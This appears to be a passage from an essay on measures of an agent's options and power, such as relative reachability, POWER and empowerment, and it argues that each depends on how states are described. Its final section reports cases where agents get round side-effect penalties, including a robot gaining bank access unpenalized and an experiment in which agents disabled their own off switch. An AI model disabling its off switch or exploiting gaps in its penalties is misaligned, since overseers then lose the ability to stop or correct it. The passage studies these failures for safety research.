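### A key and a lamp

Even if the agent controls every outcome and visits everything it can reach, its score still gives every listed state equal weight. For example, suppose a robot stands in a hall with ten locked rooms, a key on a table and a lamp. Its log records its location, whether it holds the key and whether the lamp is on.

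One robot repeatedly picks up the key and puts it down, and another switches the lamp on and off. If each spends equal time in its two states, both score 1 bit. Taking the key and switching on the lamp each change one bit of the log, but only the key gives access to ten more rooms.

A longer run can partly correct this. A robot that uses the key can be in the hall without the key, in the hall with it, or in any of the ten rooms. Leaving the lamp aside, that makes 12 states and a maximum score of 3.58 bits. However, a robot in an otherwise empty hall can also score 3.58 bits if the lamp has twelve brightness levels. On this measure, eleven extra brightness levels count as much as a key and ten rooms. The cardinality rule has the same problem when a menu contains near-duplicates.

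Using the complete state of the environment instead of a selective log still requires someone to choose what counts. Suppose a security camera films the robot. The recording is part of the state of the building, so every distinguishable sequence of moves leads to a different state. With four moves to choose from at each step, the robot can reach 4¹⁰ states in ten steps, or about a million, whether it can roam the whole building or only move slightly inside a locked cupboard. A count of complete states therefore rates the free robot and the confined one as having equally many options. To get a sensible answer, someone has to decide to exclude the recording.

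### Options that are not single states

A list of reachable states also doesn't show whether an agent can visit one after another. In one building, a robot can enter either of two rooms and come back out. In another, whichever room it enters locks it in. The robot can reach the same two rooms in each building, but it can deliver parcels to both rooms only in the first.

Turner and colleagues avoid this problem by treating whole visitation distributions as the options, which makes the two buildings differ. They still need a way to measure power from a set of distributions. Counting the distributions would give weight to policies that no goal requires. For example, an agent that can stay in either of two neighbouring states can also alternate between them forever, but alternating would never be better than staying in the more rewarding state.

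The premises fail independently, so fixing one does not fix the others. Several researchers have instead built measures of options or power based on what an agent could reach, which goals it could achieve, or how much its actions influence what follows, rather than on where it happens to go.

### Relative reachability

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, want an agent to do its task without needless damage, such as breaking a vase that stands in its way. They subtract a penalty from the agent's reward when it makes states harder to reach. The reachability of state y from state x is

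R(x; y) = max E[γᴺ],

where N is the number of steps the agent takes to get from x to y and the maximum is over all policies. With γ = 1, this is just the highest probability of ever getting there. If s′ is a baseline state, such as the one that would have resulted had the agent done nothing, the penalty for being in state s is

d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) Σ max(R(s′; y) − R(s; y), 0),

where the sum runs over all states y and |S| is their number.

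A simpler penalty would depend only on whether the agent can get back to the baseline. But then any irreversible act gets the maximum penalty, whether the agent breaks one vase or a hundred. Krakovna and colleagues compared this penalty with relative reachability in a small grid where a box blocks the way to a goal. The shortest route pushes the box into a corner, where it stays forever, while a slightly longer route leaves it movable. The agent took the shortest route under the simpler penalty but learned the safer one under relative reachability.

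Dividing by |S| gives every listed state the same weight, so the penalty depends on how the environment is divided into states. Suppose a robot can use two rooms, and its map lists one as a single state and the other as eight states, one per tile. With γ = 1, the penalty for losing access to the tiled room is 8/9, while the penalty for losing the other is 1/9. If the map lists each room as one state, the penalty for losing either is 1/2.

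Even a complete list can give identical objects very different weights. Ten identical vases that can break but not be mended have 2¹⁰ combinations of whole and broken. Breaking the first vase puts half of these combinations out of reach, breaking the second removes another quarter, and so on down to the tenth, which removes a fraction of about 0.001. An agent that has already broken nine vases therefore has little reason to spare the last.

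Krakovna and colleagues suggest weighting each state, perhaps with weights learned from human feedback, because people value access to some states far more than others. They also suggest using a set of representative states when there are too many to list. Either change could improve the penalty, but both require someone to decide which states matter.

### Power as an average over goals

Turner and colleagues ask how well an agent could do on average across many possible goals. A goal is a reward function R that assigns a number to every state. They define

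POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) E[V\*(s) − R(s)],

where V\*(s) is the highest discounted reward that any policy can collect from state s, and the average is over reward functions. Subtracting R(s) leaves out the reward for the current state, which the agent can no longer affect. The factor in front turns the total into an average per step.

Suppose each state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1. An agent that can never leave its state has a POWER of 1/2, the average of one such number. An agent that can stay in either of two states has a POWER of 2/3, the average of the larger of two such numbers. An agent that can stay where it is but can visit the neighbouring state only every other step has a POWER of 0.59 when γ = 0.9. The number of reachable states is the same for the last two agents.

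This measure handles combinations well, but the choice of description now affects it through the distribution of rewards. Turner and colleagues point out that POWER is sensitive to this distribution. If the only reward is for being in a state with no exit, an agent in that state has the highest POWER possible.

They respond by comparing two states under every permutation of a distribution, meaning every way of reassigning its rewards among the states. As in their result about actions, a state that offers a copy of another's useful options has more POWER than the other under at least as many permutations as it has less. This counts every permutation equally, though they acknowledge in a footnote that some are more likely to arise in practice, because designers try to choose good reward functions. The count also takes the list of states as given, so it applies the principle of indifference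 to whatever list someone has written down.

Turner later extended the argument to goals that depend on whole histories, and found that the result depends on what the histories record. A small constructed example shows why. An agent sees an image of four black or white pixels and flips one pixel per step for three steps. If it flips pixel 1 on its first step, it "dies" and its later actions have no effect. The table shows how many futures are distinct under different kinds of goal.

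| What the goal depends on | Futures after flipping pixel 1 first | Futures after flipping pixel 2 first |
|---|---|---|
| Final image | 1 | 7 |
| Sequence of images | 1 | 16 |
| Sequence of images and actions | 16 | 16 |

If every sequence of images gets an independent random value, dying leads to the best of these 17 futures only 1 time in 17, so staying alive is best for most goals. If the values also depend on the agent's actions, dying and staying alive are equally likely to be best, because a dead agent can still take 16 different sequences of actions, even though they have no effect. Turner therefore concludes that the tendency to keep options open is strong for goals about observation histories, weaker for goals about states, and absent for goals about observations and actions together.

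There is good reason to exclude goals such as pressing ineffective buttons in a particular order, since hardly anyone wants a machine to do that, but excluding them relies on a judgement about goals rather than a fact about the environment. Turner has since warned that the theorems are a poor guide to real AI systems, because their policies are not optimal and their training rewards are not their goals.

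### Empowerment

Empowerment measures control directly. Let A be a sequence of n actions that the agent fixes in advance, and let O be the observation it receives at the end. Empowerment is the largest possible mutual information between them,

max I(A; O), with I(A; O) = E[log (p(o | a)/p(o))],

where the maximum is over probability distributions on the action sequences. As with entropy relative to a reference measure, a smooth, invertible change of coordinates leaves this ratio unchanged, but here nobody has to supply the measure. A robot therefore has the same empowerment whether its log records speed or kinetic energy.

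Empowerment also excludes variation due to chance. In the example with TEST and RANDOM, the agent's action in a given world can transmit at most 0.32 bits to its final state, compared with 1 bit if it could choose between A and B. Empowerment is also higher when the robot has the key. With the key, the robot in the hall can stay put, drop the key, switch the lamp or enter any of ten rooms in one step, which makes 13 outcomes and 3.70 bits. Without the key, it has three outcomes and 1.58 bits.

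Another constructed example compares the measures. In one step, a robot can move between two rooms or stay where it is. In the second column of figures, the map divides the right-hand room into eight tiles, and the robot can move to any of them. In the third column, the right-hand room is undivided but has a screen that shows one of eight pictures at random.

| Measure | Two rooms | Eight tiles on the right | Eight random pictures on the right |
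|---|---|---|---|
| Reachable states | 2 | 9 | 9 |
| Highest state entropy | 1 bit | 3.17 bits | 3.17 bits |
| Empowerment over one step | 1 bit | 3.17 bits | 1 bit |
| POWER with independent uniform rewards | 0.67 | 0.90 | 0.63 |

The pictures affect state entropy but not empowerment. They slightly lower POWER, because a room whose reward varies at random has a reward close to average, which leaves less to gain from choosing. All four measures, however, rise when the mapmaker draws the tiles, although the robot could already stand anywhere in the room. The robot controls which tile it stands on, but whether that gives it nine options or two depends on what the tiles are used for.

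Empowerment thus doesn't depend on the choice of coordinates, but it does depend on how the system is described. Merging observations can only lower it or leave it unchanged, and a more detailed sensor can raise it. With continuous controls and no noise, it can be infinite, because a robot that could set and read its speed exactly could encode any number of digits in that speed. It becomes finite once the designer specifies the noise, the available actions or the width of the bins. The designer also chooses n, the number of steps to look ahead.

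Viteri and colleagues give an example of how much the sensors matter. A machine has an alarm that will either ring once after an unknown delay or never ring. At startup the agent makes a permanent choice between two modes, inspection and play. Inspection reveals whether the alarm will ever ring but turns off a display. Play keeps the display on, and the agent's buttons control the digit it shows, while the colour changes at random. Empowerment correctly ignores the colour, but it assigns 1 bit to control of the digit and nothing to information about the alarm. An agent that maximizes empowerment therefore always chooses play, even if the digit has no further use.

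Krakovna and colleagues raise a different objection, that empowerment does not depend on which outcomes an agent controls. Suppose an agent at a conveyor-belt restaurant destroys a dish of sushi and puts a vase in its place. It has lost some possibilities and gained others, so its empowerment may be the same as before. A penalty for lost empowerment would then not apply to destroying the sushi.

### Measuring other people's power

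The same choices arise when one agent estimates another's options. In work by Franzmeyer and colleagues, a helper earns reward for increasing a leader's choice, which it estimates by looking 1, 3 or 12 steps ahead. Whether a door counts as an option for the leader depends on this setting. With a short horizon, the helper would probably not open the door, because the states behind it are too many steps away to affect the estimate.

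Franzmeyer and colleagues also discuss the danger that a helper might keep the leader out of places where estimated choice is low. A narrow passage, for example, offers few states at each step but may lead to the only thing the leader wants.

More recent work starts from goals instead of states. In *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, Heitzig and Potham (2025) propose that an AI agent should aim to preserve and increase people's ability to pursue a wide variety of goals. Their measure accounts for people's limited rationality and social norms, and it penalizes inequality and risk. The agent maximizes it softly, favouring actions that increase human power without always choosing the best one. They conclude that this might be safer than having an agent maximize a direct measure of utility.

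*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) builds a measure of human power in stages. It starts with how capable a person is of attaining one particular goal, given a model of how people with that goal behave. It combines these capabilities into the person's power, then combines across people, across time and finally across possible futures. Modelling behaviour is an advantage over counting reachable states, because a hidden exit adds little to people's power if the model predicts that they will never find it.

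The set of possible goals now takes the place of the list of states, so dividing one goal into many similar ones could change the result. Combining scores across people adds a difficulty that single-agent measures do not have, because the method of combining them can change which policy scores higher. Suppose one policy leaves two people with four attainable goals each, and another leaves one person with one goal and the other with nine. The second policy scores higher if we add the counts, with 10 goals to 8, but the first scores higher if we add the base-2 logarithms of the counts, with 4 bits to 3.17.

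Counts and bits always give the same ranking for one person, but for a group, choosing between them means choosing how much weight to give equality. Heitzig and Potham make this choice explicit by building aversion to inequality into their measure, which is better than letting it depend on an arbitrary unit.

### Units and purposes

A defender of coverage scores can accept all of this and reply that every measurement needs units. The number given for a length depends on whether it is measured in metres or feet, but nobody rejects lengths for that reason. On this view, a description of states is just another unit, and researchers need only state which one they use.

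A coverage score is more like a price index than a length, because a change of description can reverse the ranking of two agents, whereas changing from metres to feet never changes which of two tables is longer. Whether prices rose faster in one country than in another can likewise depend on which goods are in the basket and how they are weighted. Price indices are still useful because statisticians choose a basket for a purpose, such as tracking what a typical household pays, and publish what it contains.

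The best reply to the sceptic is that an agent's purpose can justify which states we count and how we weight them, and I think this reply succeeds. A warehouse owner who needs to know which of 40 shelves a robot can restock can list the shelves, give more weight to any that matter more, and ignore the robot's posture, the lamps and the pictures on the walls. These choices aren't arbitrary, because the owner can explain each one by what the robot is for, and someone who disagrees can dispute the explanation.

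A declared description supports claims such as "after the repair, the robot can reach 35 of the 40 shelves within 200 steps, compared with 28 before". Both measurements must use the same list, weights and horizon. They must also separate what the agent can bring about from what happens by chance or habit, which a coverage score from ordinary runs does not do by itself. Sending the robot to each shelf in turn and recording how often it succeeds would be more convincing.

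A declared description does not support a claim about an agent's total power. No single description gives both a warehouse robot and a share-trading program a natural score. If someone reports that one has 12 bits of power and the other 9, the difference depends as much on the two descriptions used as on the two agents.

Some comparisons hold under every description of the states. If an agent on a ledge can certainly get down into a pit but could never climb out, then it can eventually reach everything from the ledge that it could reach from the pit, and more. The pit's coverage score can never be higher than the ledge's, however the states are merged, split or weighted, provided no weight is negative and there is no time limit. Such comparisons need no units, but they are rare. They do not show how large a difference is, and they cannot rank two agents when each can reach something the other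 cannot.

### What a penalty or reward misses

The choice of description becomes a safety problem when designers use one of these measures to control an agent's behavior, because a penalty or reward on coverage leaves out whatever the description omits.

Suppose a designer wants to stop a robot from gaining power and penalizes any increase in the number of rooms it can reach. If the robot obtains the password to the building's bank account, the number of rooms it can reach stays the same, so it receives no penalty. It could then pay people to open doors, and the penalty would apply only at that point, if at all.

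Rewards have the same gap. A helper rewarded for the number of rooms its owner can reach might remove the lock from the front door so that the owner can get in without a key. This raises the owner's score, which doesn't reflect that burglars can now get in too. This can happen without any intent to let burglars in, because the best policy gives up anything outside the description if doing so raises the score even slightly.

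Adding detail to the description fixes some problems and creates others. An agent rewarded for coverage can raise its score by changing television channels or the shade of a lamp's light once the description includes them. Under a penalty that averages over all states, thousands of trivial entries can reduce the penalty for losing an important one to almost nothing.

The formula can also leave things out. Krakovna and colleagues tested agents that could disable an off switch, which would otherwise end the run before they reached their goal. Their baseline was a run in which the agent does nothing from the start. The agent disabled the switch when the penalty counted only losses of reachability, but not when it counted gains as well. This is probably because an agent that keeps running can reach more states than one that is off, so disabling the switch incurs no penalty when only losses count.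 Krakovna and colleagues warn, however, that penalizing gains can discourage the useful changes that people want an agent to make.
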